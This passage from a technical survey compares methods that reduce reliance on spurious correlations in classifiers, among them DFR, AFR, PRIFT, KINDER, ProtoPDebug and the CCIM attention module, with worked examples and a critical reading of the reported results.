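Group subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, yet it performed about as well as Group DRO and ran seven times faster per pass through the data. On MultiNLI, it fell nine points behind Group DRO. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are too rare in that dataset to dominate training, so removing their influence does not make up for the discarded data. DFR avoids some of this loss because it learns the features from all the training data and discards examples only when it refits the last layer.

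Tuning ERM for worst-group accuracy, as in the ERM row, closes more than half of the gap between the ERM baseline of Kirichenko and colleagues and DFR on Waterbirds, and about four fifths of it on CelebA. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected settings by average accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets. Much of DFR's gain therefore comes from simply having group labels for validation.

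### Automatic feature reweighting

AFR, which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) propose in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refits the last layer without a balanced set. It trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and refits the last layer on the other 20%, giving more weight to examples that the network gets wrong. The weight of example i is

μᵢ ∝ β_y · exp(−γ p̂ᵢ)

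where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, γ controls the emphasis on errors, and β_y is one divided by the number of examples in the class. A second penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

On Waterbirds, γ = 4.4 gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. An example whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.1 then counts about 50 times as much as one of the same class at 0.99. The 20% has to be held out because a network that fits all its training data makes no errors on that data to learn from.

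AFR takes about 6% longer than ERM. It still uses group labels to choose γ and the penalty strength, but it needs very few. On Waterbirds, five labeled examples were nearly enough, whereas DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than ERM. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use no group labels. They refit the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class and select settings by accuracy on environments inferred from the network's predictions.

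Errors are an imperfect substitute for group labels. On CelebA, the second-worst group is about 14 times as large as the worst, so upweighting errors mostly helps the second-worst group. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find better weights from the predictions and labels, but it could not balance the groups either. Refitting the same last layer with weights that did balance the groups reached up to 86%, compared with AFR's 82.0%.

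### What a new last layer cannot do

DFR needs examples from every group, but when the correlation is perfect, the training data contain none from the minority groups. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) faced this problem with photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases show a colored patch on the skin, but no malignant case does, so the researchers had to paste patches onto malignant images to create the missing group.

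| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a gain of 21 points for the group that was worst under ERM. Worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%, because a different group became the worst. The patch probably did not cause the original errors, since ERM was equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without one. Benign training images outnumber malignant ones by more than seven to one, so DFR may have helped mainly by balancing the classes.

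Le and colleagues also inspected individual features and found that some of those DFR kept responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one. Refitting the last layer can only keep or drop such a feature as a whole. They caution that the activation maps behind this finding may be inaccurate, but *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) also finds mixed features and traces them largely to the averaging over image locations before the last layer.

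A new last layer also cannot use a core feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a car or truck, and made the vehicle the core feature. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the refitted network recognized the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without digits. When the digit always agreed with the label, refitting worked only about as well as refitting on features from a network trained on digits alone, which gave 61.4%.

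The same control weakens one of their more impressive results. When coats and dresses replaced vehicles, refitting reached high accuracy even under a perfect correlation. But refitting on the features of a network trained only on digits gave 92.1% accuracy, so features can be useful for recognizing clothes even if the network learned nothing about clothes.

Sometimes a network's earlier layers contain useful information that is missing from the last layer's features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fit the new classifier on selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining the earlier layers on the small balanced set is not a substitute. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on such a set, worst-group accuracy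 on Waterbirds fell to 35.6%.

Larger changes in behavior may require training the features as well as the last layer. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images without the original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

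## Removing the bias with prototypes

Last-layer retraining works best with examples from every group. Prototype methods instead try to locate the bias in the representation, using a written description of the spurious feature, averages over examples that contain it, or a person's judgment of image patches.

A prototype is a vector in the representation space, and what it stands for determines how a method uses it:

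- A confounder prototype (in the loose sense of "confounder") stands for one value of the spurious feature, such as a writing style. The method subtracts some or all of each representation's component along this vector.
- A class prototype stands for a label. The classifier compares a new example with the prototypes of all classes and favors the nearest.
- A part prototype stands for a piece of an image, such as a wing. The network searches new photographs for similar patches. If a prototype matches patches of sky, the remedy is to replace it, not to subtract it.

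### Linear erasure

The simplest way to remove a feature is to find a direction v of length 1 that represents it and subtract each representation's component along v. A representation h becomes h − ⟨h, v⟩v, where ⟨h, v⟩ is the inner product. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) finds such directions by training a linear classifier to predict the spurious feature. It removes the direction that the classifier uses, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats. LEACE replaces this loop with a single formula based on covariances. As Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) explain in *KINDER*, LEACE prevents every linear classifier from detecting the feature while changing the representations as little as possible. Both methods need examples labeled with the spurious feature, and a nonlinear classifier may still be able to detect it.

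### PRIFT: subtracting a described style

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that linear erasure removes everything along the chosen direction, including any information about the label. They also object to training extra classifiers to find the direction, which INLP does but LEACE, which uses a formula, does not. Their alternative, PRIFT, takes the direction from a written prompt and removes only part of the component along it.

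One of their datasets consists of Yelp reviews that a language model could misjudge by their style. Its makers rewrote each review in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway, so that most Shakespearean reviews are positive and most Hemingway reviews are negative. PRIFT handles it as follows:

1. Write a prompt for each style, such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway". Encode it with the same network that encodes the reviews, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the confounder prototype v_s.
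2. Measure how strongly a review shows the style by its intensity α = ⟨h, v_s⟩, where h is the representation of the review.
3. Average the intensities of all training reviews in that style to get ᾱ_s.
4. Subtract the deviation from this average: ĥ = h − λ(α − ᾱ_s)v_s, where λ is the strength of the correction.
5. Train a linear classifier on the corrected representations, using Group DRO's update to give more weight to groups with a high loss.

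The classifier has one output for each combination of label and style. The weights for each output start as the sum of the style's prototype and a class prototype, which comes from a prompt for the label. A prediction counts as correct if the label is right, even if the style is wrong.

Steps 3 to 5 require knowing the style of each review. If nobody has labeled the styles, PRIFT assigns each review to the confounder prototype with the highest intensity. Someone still has to know what the spurious feature is to write the prompts.

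### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the Shakespeare prompt has the prototype (1, 0) and the Hemingway prompt has (−1, 0). The first coordinate then measures style, and the second measures sentiment. There are four reviews, each with a representation of length 1. In each style, the positive review has an intensity of 0.8 and the negative one 0.6, so the average is 0.7.

| Review | Original | Corrected with λ = 1 | Then rescaled to length 1 | Corrected along both prototypes |
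|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, positive | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.76, 0.65) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Shakespeare, negative | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.7, −0.8) | (0.66, −0.75) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Hemingway, positive | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.7, 0.6) | (−0.76, 0.65) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Hemingway, negative | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.7, −0.8) | (−0.66, −0.75) | (0.6, −0.8) |

Gao and colleagues state that all corrected reviews of a style have the same intensity, and that the correction does not change information in directions orthogonal to the prototype. The "λ = 1" column shows both properties. Every Shakespearean review now has an intensity of 0.7, and its second coordinate is unchanged.

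Reviews of the same style get equal intensities only if the strength λ is 1, because the corrected intensity is (1 − λ)α + λᾱ_s. With λ = 0.5, the two Shakespearean reviews would have intensities of 0.75 and 0.65. Gao and colleagues do not list λ among their settings, but they omit it from the formula when they discuss their results, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1.

Their algorithm has an optional last step that rescales each corrected representation to length 1. In the example, the two Shakespearean reviews then have intensities of 0.76 and 0.66, which restores half of the difference that the correction removed.

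With several confounders, the property also requires orthogonal prototypes. The general formula subtracts a deviation along every confounder prototype, whereas the algorithm uses only the prototype of the review's own style. If two prototypes have the inner product c and both strengths are 1, the corrected intensity on the first prototype is

ᾱ₁ − c(α₂ − ᾱ₂)

This equals ᾱ₁ for every review only if c = 0 or the intensities on the second prototype do not vary. In the example, c = −1, and the general formula turns each review into its mirror image. The positive Shakespearean review moves to where the positive Hemingway review was, and the intensities vary as much as before. Real prompts are unlikely to produce exactly opposite prototypes, but two prompts that differ only in an author's name are also unlikely to produce orthogonal ones.

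Even when the correction works as intended, a review's style can still be identified. All Shakespearean reviews have a first coordinate of 0.7 and all Hemingway reviews have −0.7, so the sign of this coordinate is enough to tell them apart. If the styles had overlapped along this axis, the correction would have made them easier to distinguish, because it gives every review in a style the same value. Style can be hidden along this axis only if the two styles have the same average.

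This matters because the spurious correlation is a difference between styles. In the Yelp training data, 76% of the Shakespearean reviews are positive, compared with 27% of the Hemingway reviews. A classifier that used only style would classify 74% of the training reviews correctly, and it could still do so after the correction. Gao and colleagues argue that deviations within a style are most responsible for spurious correlations, but they acknowledge that PRIFT does not completely erase style.

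The last training step may explain why the method can help anyway. The classifier has separate outputs for each style, so it can in effect learn a separate boundary between positive and negative reviews for each style. Within a style, the corrected coordinate is constant, so the boundary has to depend on other features. The group reweighting counteracts the unequal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

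### PRIFT's results

Gao and colleagues tested PRIFT on the Yelp reviews, CivilComments, MultiNLI and a set of beer reviews. They used E5, a pretrained text encoder, and trained only a linear classifier on its corrected output. The beer task is to predict how a reviewer rated the palate (the feel of the beer in the mouth), but each text also contains a passage about the beer's appearance or aroma. Texts with a passage on appearance mostly have low palate ratings, and those with a passage on aroma mostly have high ones.

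The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Prompts only" means classification with the label prompts and no training. CCR is an earlier method that combines causal inference with reweighting.

| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 55.6% | 66.1% | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| ERM | 57.4% | 67.9% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| AFR | 68.7% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| CCR | 70.7% | 75.2% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
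| PRIFT | 74.1% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 93.0% |

PRIFT did best on three datasets and matched CCR on the beer reviews. However, its CivilComments result is uncertain because the paper gives three different values. The result is 74.12% in the main tables, which is 16.7 points above ERM, but 78.12% in the prose and 88.12% in an appendix table that lists the same average accuracy as the main tables. The abstract reports an improvement of more than 20 points, which is consistent with the two higher values but not with the one in the main tables.

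That appendix table reports an experiment in which language models read the training texts and wrote the confounder prompts. Prompts by GPT-4o gave 87.4% on CivilComments and 90.0% on Yelp. The CivilComments figure is hard to reconcile with the mere 78.2% that PRIFT reached when Gao and colleagues gave it the true value of the spurious feature for every comment. The Yelp figure is more plausible because it is about one point below the result with hand-written prompts.

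The differences between PRIFT and other methods may also reflect different encoders. Gao and colleagues state that "prompts only" uses the same encoder as PRIFT, but they do not say this of the other methods. They give worst-group accuracies on MultiNLI of 77.7% for Group DRO and 74.7% for Deep Feature Reweighting. Kirichenko and colleagues published the same figures in 2022, so these probably come from a different language model.

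The ablation is more informative about the correction itself. It adds the projection of step 4 and the group reweighting of step 5 separately:

| Version | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.4% | 67.9% | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| Projection only | 65.8% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Reweighting only | 63.4% | 71.4% | 85.6% | 70.0% |
| Both | 74.1% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 93.0% |

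Adding the projection to the reweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 5.6 to 23 points, which is the best evidence that the projection is useful. But on the beer reviews, the projection alone lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.0% to 82.13%, and the reweighting alone lowered it to 70.0%. Only 65 beer reviews in the training set combine a passage on appearance with a high rating, so results for the smallest group may be unstable.

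Gao and colleagues write that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. This is true on CivilComments and MultiNLI, but on Yelp the combined gain is 9.9 points, less than the 10.9-point sum of the separate gains. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Yelp also differs between tables, at 81.2% in this one and 85.0% in the main one.

Labels for the spurious feature helped only when there were enough of them. Assigning each comment to the nearest prototype gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% on CivilComments. A classifier trained on labels for 10% of the data gave 70.4%, and one trained on labels for all the data gave 77.7%.

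Naming Hemingway in the prompts worked about as well as describing "short, direct, and concise sentences", so the encoder does not need to recognize an author's name. But swapping the two label prompts reduced worst-group accuracy on Yelp from 91.2% to 13.3%. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier uses the meaning of the prompts. The drop also suggests that 25 rounds of training on correct labels barely changed the classifier's starting weights. Some of PRIFT's performance may therefore come from these starting weights, which the ablation does not test separately.

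### KINDER: removing differences between averages

KINDER treats averages in the opposite way from PRIFT. It removes the differences between the group averages and leaves the variation within each group. In the two-dimensional example, the average Shakespearean review is (0.7, −0.1) and the average Hemingway review is (−0.7, −0.1). They differ only in the first coordinate, so projecting it out removes the style but keeps the sentiment, leaving reviews at (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.8) in both styles.

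Mogharabin and colleagues designed the method to make models fairer, so their groups are the values of a protected attribute, such as gender or dialect, and not combinations of that attribute with a label. First-order KINDER, the simplest version, has four steps:

1. Replace the representation z with M random Fourier features, √(2/M) · cos(ωⱼ·z + bⱼ), where each ωⱼ is a random vector and each bⱼ a random angle. The experiments use between 128 and 1,024 of these features.
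2. For each group, keep a running average of these features during training. The averages are the confounder prototypes.
3. Subtract the overall average from each prototype, stack the results in a matrix, and apply a singular value decomposition. This finds orthogonal directions that account for the differences between the prototypes. With G groups, there are at most G − 1 of them.
4. Collect the directions in a matrix U and project them out: R = X(I − UUᵀ), where each row of X contains the features of one example. Only R goes to the rest of the network.

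The cosines in step 1 let the method detect differences that a plain average misses. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one group and is −2 or 2 equally often in another. Both averages are 0, so comparing them shows no difference to remove. The averages of the cosines are 1 and −0.42. More generally, inner products of the random features approximate the Gaussian kernel, a standard measure of similarity that decreases with distance.

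Higher-order versions also compare how the features vary together within each group (second order) and approximate further moments of their distribution (third order and above). All versions need group labels to compute the prototypes, but new examples don't need labels once the projection is fixed.

### What KINDER guarantees

The projection makes the group averages identical in the space of random features, provided that the averages are exact and U contains every direction in which they differ. Higher-order versions extend this to the other statistics they compare. Mogharabin and colleagues call this property prototype-space independence and contrast it with INLP and LEACE, which protect only against linear classifiers. The first-order version differs less from those methods than this contrast suggests, because equal averages prevent a linear classifier on the random features from detecting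 the group, but a nonlinear one may still succeed.

Full statistical independence between the representation and the group requires stronger assumptions, and Mogharabin and colleagues prove it in two cases. The first result assumes that the compared statistics determine the entire distribution of the projected features. The second uses a simpler projection without random features, and assumes that each group's representation is a linear transformation plus a shift of one hidden vector, whose distribution is the same in every group.

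This last assumption does not fit a spurious correlation well. If tweets in one dialect are mostly positive and tweets in another are mostly negative, a hidden vector that includes the sentiment cannot have the same distribution in both. Making the vector fully independent of dialect would therefore remove useful signal, as it would on Waterbirds. Veitch and colleagues' condition for label-generated features avoids this conflict because it requires the distributions to match only among examples with the same label.

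The same imbalance affects the prototypes. If most Shakespearean reviews are positive, the difference between the two average reviews includes some sentiment, and the projection can remove the wrong direction. Mogharabin and colleagues describe a variant that keeps a separate prototype for each combination of group and label, which reduces this risk but also requires task labels.

An experiment on Moji, a dataset of tweets, tests how much bias the projection removes. The task is to classify sentiment, and the protected attribute is the tweet's dialect, either African-American or Standard American English. Sentiment and dialect agree in 90% of the tweets, so this is KINDER's clearest test on a strong spurious correlation. All values below are relative to the random features before projection. The dependence values are HSIC, a kernel-based measure that can detect nonlinear relationships.

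| Version | Dependence on dialect | Difference in averages | Difference in covariances | Change to the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 16% |
| Second order | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 36% |
| Third order | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 54% |

First-order KINDER should have made the averages equal, but it reduced the measured difference by only 0.2%, and it is unclear why. The higher orders removed much more of the dependence but also changed the representation more. Even the third-order version left 43% of the measured dependence.

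### KINDER's results

For classification on Moji, Mogharabin and colleagues applied each method to representations from BERT. They measured the difference between dialects in the share of tweets classified correctly, separately for positive and negative tweets. KINDER reduced the larger of these gaps from 25.6 to 16.7 points. INLP and LEACE left it almost unchanged, at 25.3 and 26.3 points. KINDER also raised the F1 score for the worse-served dialect from 62.1% to 65.3%, although overall accuracy fell by 0.9 points. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, and these experiments average it over the classes.)

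The results were more mixed on Bias in Bios, where the task is to predict a person's profession from their biography, out of 28 professions, and the protected attribute is gender. The table shows averages over three runs. Each gap is the difference between men and women in the share of a profession's biographies classified correctly, and the typical gap is the root mean square of these gaps across professions.

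| Method | Accuracy | F1 for the worse-served gender | Largest gap | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 80.1% | 66.4% | 52.4 points | 19.6 points |
| INLP | 79.0% | 66.9% | 46.6 points | 14.7 points |
| LEACE | 79.4% | 67.1% | 47.9 points | 13.0 points |
| KINDER | 82.1% | 71.7% | 48.0 points | 14.3 points |

KINDER had the highest accuracy and F1, but it did not treat men and women the most equally. The largest gap between them was smaller with INLP, and the typical gap was smaller with LEACE. Mogharabin and colleagues chose every method's settings by task performance on validation data, so the versions compared may not be the fairest each method can produce.

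The task on MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records, was to predict which patients would die in hospital. In the main results, KINDER reduced the fairness gap between races from 23.2 to 15.4 points and raised accuracy for the worst combination of race, gender and age from 65.8% to 68.7%. Neither improvement appeared when Mogharabin and colleagues repeated the experiment three times and selected settings by average performance. The gap between races rose from 20.6 to 22.1 points, with a standard deviation of 8.3, and accuracy for the worst combination stayed at 50.0%. Overall F1 still improved, from 41.7% to 46.2%. Group DRO reached 56.0% for the worst combination in the same setup, but with a standard deviation of 13.4 points, so this comparison is inconclusive too.

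The hospital data also show that cleaning a representation after training can lower accuracy. Accuracy was 92.0% when KINDER was part of the network throughout training. It was 80.6% when Mogharabin and colleagues replaced the network's own classifier with a newly fitted linear one, as they did for the erasure methods. Much of KINDER's lead over INLP and LEACE on this task therefore comes from training the classifier together with the cleaned features.

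### ProtoPDebug: forgetting the wrong parts

PRIFT and KINDER need someone to name the spurious feature before training. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPDebug, a method that lets a person find the feature by inspecting a trained network. The method works on a kind of image classifier called a part-prototype network, or ProtoPNet.

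A ProtoPNet converts an image into a grid of vectors, one per region, and compares each of them with a set of learned part prototypes. The activation of a prototype p on a region q is

act(p, q) = log(‖p − q‖² + 1) − log(‖p − q‖² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. The activation is high when p and q are close, and the network keeps only the highest value over all regions. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these values. A person can therefore see which patches led to a prediction, and a prototype that matches the sky behind a seabird is easy to recognize.

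The debugging procedure runs in rounds:

1. For each prototype, show the person the training images that activate it most, with the matching region highlighted. The experiments used five or ten images per prototype.
2. If the region is irrelevant to the class, cut it out and add it to a list of forbidden patches, either for this class or for all classes. If the region is a particularly good one, add it to a list of patches to remember.
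3. Train the network further with two extra terms in its loss, then start the next round. Stop when the person finds no more irrelevant prototypes.

For each class, the forgetting term takes the highest activation of the class's prototypes on its forbidden patches, then averages these values over the classes. With ε = 10⁻⁸, as in the experiments, the activation is 18.4 if a prototype is identical to a forbidden patch, 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1, and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. The penalty is therefore severe for near copies of the patch and weak for anything else. The remembering term raises the lowest activation on the patches worth keeping.

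The person judges a patch once and the penalty applies to every image, so this takes less annotation than earlier methods that need a mask of the irrelevant pixels in each image. Bontempelli and colleagues compared the two approaches on five bird species, after adding a colored square to all the training images of three of them. The test images had no squares. With one forbidden patch per square, ProtoPDebug performed as well on the test images as a network trained without any squares. IAIA-BL, an earlier method that uses masks, did worse even with masks for all training images. Because every training image of the three species had a square, last-layer retraining would have had no images of those species without squares to learn from.

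Colored squares are easy to spot and cut out, so Bontempelli and colleagues also ran a more natural test on the five bird species for which the background caused the most trouble. After two rounds of corrections, the average F1 score had risen from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' strongest activation that fell on the bird had risen from 0.68 to 0.88. F1 improved for four species and fell slightly for the fifth. In the first round, blocking one spurious feature led the network to use another. For one species, it switched from tree branches to a chain.

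The hardest test was to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training data contained 250 positive and 7,390 negative images from different collections, so marks and artifacts from each collection could reveal the label. The test images came from other sources. After three rounds of correcting only obvious errors, such as prototypes on elbows or outside the body, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

This was a large improvement from a very low starting point, but 0.54 is still a poor result. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so random guessing would score about 0.49 if the score is an average over the two classes, as in the bird experiments. If the score covers only the positive class, calling every image positive would score 0.51. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that a medical expert could improve the network further by marking which parts of the lungs are relevant.

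ProtoPDebug resembles last-layer retraining, since these experiments froze the pretrained layers and changed mainly the prototypes. It can steer the network away from a spurious patch only if the pretrained features include a better cue. It also works only if the spurious feature occupies a recognizable region. A person can cross out a patch of sky much more easily than the overall brightness of a scan.

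A ProtoPNet normally replaces each prototype with the nearest real training patch from time to time, so that people can see exactly what the prototype represents. Bontempelli and colleagues turned this step off because it pulled prototypes toward the spurious features. This weakens the visual inspection, since the highlighted regions show what a prototype responds to, but the prototype need not correspond to any actual patch.

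### Several prototypes per class

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses class prototypes without trying to identify the spurious feature. The method trains a network by ERM, freezes its features, and replaces the last layer with several prototypes for each class. Different prototypes are meant to capture different groups, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water.

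Each member of the ensemble has one prototype per class. For an image with features f(x), a member gives class y the probability

P(y | x) = exp(−D(f(x), p_y)) / Σₖ exp(−D(f(x), pₖ))

where D is the distance between the two vectors after rescaling both to length 1, multiplied by a learned factor. The ensemble averages the probabilities of its members and predicts the class with the highest average.

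Members trained independently on the same data would probably all learn the same rule. To and colleagues therefore train the members one after another and penalize the absolute inner product between each new prototype and the earlier prototypes of its class, which pushes the prototypes toward orthogonal directions. They also give each member a different random subset of the data, with the same number of examples from each class.

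As an example, suppose that the features have one coordinate for the bird (positive for landbirds) and one for the background (positive for land). The first member learns to rely on the background, with prototypes (0, 1) for landbirds and (0, −1) for waterbirds. The penalty then pushes the second member to rely on the bird, with prototypes (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A landbird on water has the features (0.71, −0.71). If the learned factor is 1, the first member gives "landbird" a probability of 25% and the second gives it 75%.

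The average is exactly 50%. Diversity has produced a member that uses the core feature, but the background still has equal weight in the average. The ensemble classifies the bird correctly only if additional members also rely on the bird, or if those that do are more confident. This is easier in a real representation, where many directions may carry information about the bird.

Balanced data would remove the background's influence on the prediction, as in last-layer retraining, so To and colleagues recommend group-balanced data whenever group labels are available. They tested the method without group labels on nine datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, and with group labels on six. They report that the method often had higher worst-group accuracy than the best earlier methods. On Waterbirds, the landbird images nearest to each prototype shared a theme, such as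 birds on land or birds in water, although they assigned these themes by hand afterwards.

The Waterbirds test without group labels is easier than it appears. Like Deep Feature Reweighting, the method fits its new last layer on validation data, and Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class of the Waterbirds validation set. A subset with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds is therefore roughly group-balanced too, even though nobody used the group labels to select it.

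## Removing the bias with attention

PRIFT and KINDER correct a representation that the network has already computed from the whole input. Attention instead weights locations or tokens before the network sums them into a representation. If the bird and the water are in different places, a network could keep the water out of the representation by giving the water's locations weights near zero.

Ordinary training (ERM) does not reliably produce such weights, because the labels contain no information about where the bird is. Suppose that location i contributes uᵢ to the output in favor of the correct label, and that its weight aᵢ comes from a softmax over attention scores sᵢ. The output is f = Σ aᵢuᵢ, and raising one score changes it by

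∂f/∂sᵢ = aᵢ(uᵢ − f)

Training therefore shifts attention toward locations that contribute more than the current weighted average. In a made-up example with 100 images, the bird always contributes 0.1, while the background contributes 0.5 in 95 images and −0.5 in the other five. When the bird and background have equal attention weights, the derivative of the output with respect to the background's attention score is 0.1 in the 95 images and −0.15 in the other five. The outputs are small enough that each image has a similar influence on the gradient, so the 95 images outweigh the five and attention moves to the background.

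*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* shows this happening on NICO. A network with a standard attention module focused on the ground in photographs of birds, because most birds in the training data were on the ground, and then classified a bear on the ground as a bird. But adding the module changed the network's overall accuracy on the NICO test only slightly, from 42.6% to 42.5%.

### A dictionary of contexts

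*Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses attention to counteract a bias rather than to avoid a region. The task is to recognize a person's emotion from both the person and their surroundings. The surroundings help when the face is blurred or hidden, but they can also mislead. In EMOTIC, a dataset of 23,571 images, most training photographs with a lot of vegetation show positive emotions, so a network may misjudge an unhappy person in a park.

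To measure the bias, they took the 200 scene types that occurred most often with each of three emotions. About 45% of the scene types for happiness and 40% of those for anger had zero conditional entropy, meaning the scene occurred only with the emotion or only without it. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since a scene that appears only a few times can easily have zero entropy.

Their remedy, the Contextual Causal Intervention Module (CCIM), is based on back-door adjustment. An ordinary classifier estimates

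P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

where Y is the emotion, X is the input and z is the context. Back-door adjustment replaces P(z | X), the probability of the context given this input, with P(z), the share of that context in the whole dataset:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Suppose people with a certain facial expression are happy 90% of the time in parks and 30% of the time in dim rooms, and that 60% of all photographs show parks and the other 40% show dim rooms. An ordinary classifier gives such a face a 90% probability of happiness in a park and 30% in a dim room. The adjusted estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% in both places.

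Nobody has a list of all contexts, so CCIM builds one and uses it as follows:

1. Black out the person in each training image, leaving only the surroundings.
2. Pass the masked image through a network pretrained to recognize places, which gives a vector of 2,048 features.
3. Group these vectors into clusters with k-means, using 256 clusters for EMOTIC. The average of cluster i is a context prototype zᵢ, and the cluster's share of the training images is P(zᵢ). The set of prototypes is the confounder dictionary.
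4. For each image, let an existing emotion-recognition network compute its usual representation h of the person and surroundings. Compare h with every prototype to obtain attention weights λᵢ, which sum to 1.
5. Add the weighted prototypes to the representation before the final classifier: W_h h + W_g Σ λᵢ P(zᵢ) zᵢ, where W_h and W_g are learned matrices.

The attention weights in step 4 are

λᵢ = softmax((W_q h)ᵀ(W_k zᵢ)/√d)

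where W_q and W_k are also learned and d is the length of a prototype. The exact adjustment would average the predictions for all 256 contexts. CCIM averages the prototypes instead, so it needs only one prediction per image.

### Results with five emotion-recognition networks

Yang and colleagues added CCIM to five existing networks, four of which they rebuilt from published descriptions. The table gives results without and then with the module. Results on EMOTIC and GroupWalk are in mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks people who show an emotion above those who do not, averaged over the emotions. Results on CAER-S are in accuracy.

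| Network | EMOTIC | CAER-S | GroupWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMOT-Net | 27.9% → 30.9% | 74.5% → 75.8% | 58.3% → 60.7% |
| CAER-Net | 23.9% → 26.5% | 73.5% → 74.8% | 48.5% → 50.8% |
| GNN-CNN | 28.2% → 31.7% | 77.2% → 78.7% | 53.4% → 56.4% |
| CD-Net | 28.9% → 32.3% | 85.3% → 86.6% | 60.1% → 62.8% |
| EmotiCon | 35.3% → 39.1% | 88.7% → 91.2% | 65.6% → 69.3% |

The module improved every network on every dataset, but the EMOTIC gains are concentrated in a few emotions. With EMOT-Net, average precision rose from 57.3% to 94.2% for "anticipation" and from 15.2% to 32.6% for "sympathy". These two of the 26 categories account for 47% to 74% of the total gain, depending on the network. Some other categories got worse, such as "suffering", which fell from 48.1% to 21.5% with EmotiCon.

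These experiments also do not test whether the networks stay accurate when the correlation changes. The researchers used the standard split of EMOTIC and divided CAER-S at random, so vegetation is probably as good a clue to happiness in the test images as in the training images. Removing a spurious feature would usually lower accuracy somewhat on such a test, as it did for IRM on text, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the networks rely less on context.

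Yang and colleagues argue that CCIM helps more where the bias is stronger, citing average gains of 3.3 points on EMOTIC and 1.6 on CAER-S. These gains are hard to compare because they use different measures. The paper's plots of learned features are more relevant. Without CCIM, the context features of people with the same emotion tended to cluster by place, such as sad people in hospitals, whereas with CCIM each place's cluster contained a mixture of emotions.

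### Whether the dictionary justifies the causal claim

Yang and colleagues describe CCIM as an approximation of P(Y | do(X)). There are several reasons to doubt this.

They define the confounder in their causal graph as the bias in how people collected and annotated the images, which could be a common cause of image and label. But the prototypes in the dictionary are averages of backgrounds, so they represent the spurious feature, which is a "confounder" only in the loose sense.

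Back-door adjustment also requires data on each input in every context. The calculation with parks and dim rooms works because X is only the facial expression, which occurs in both. In CCIM, X is the whole photograph, which includes the background and therefore determines the cluster. P(Y | X, z) cannot be estimated from any data when X is a photograph of a park and z is a dim room.

The attention weights also conflict with the adjustment, which must weight contexts by P(z) whatever the input. CCIM multiplies P(z) by a weight λ that depends on the image. If λ is 0.9 for parks and 0.1 for dim rooms, the products are 0.54 and 0.04, so parks get 93% of the total weight instead of 60%. This is closer to P(z | X), which the adjustment was supposed to remove. In one of the paper's examples, the vegetation prototype gets a high weight for a photograph with vegetation.

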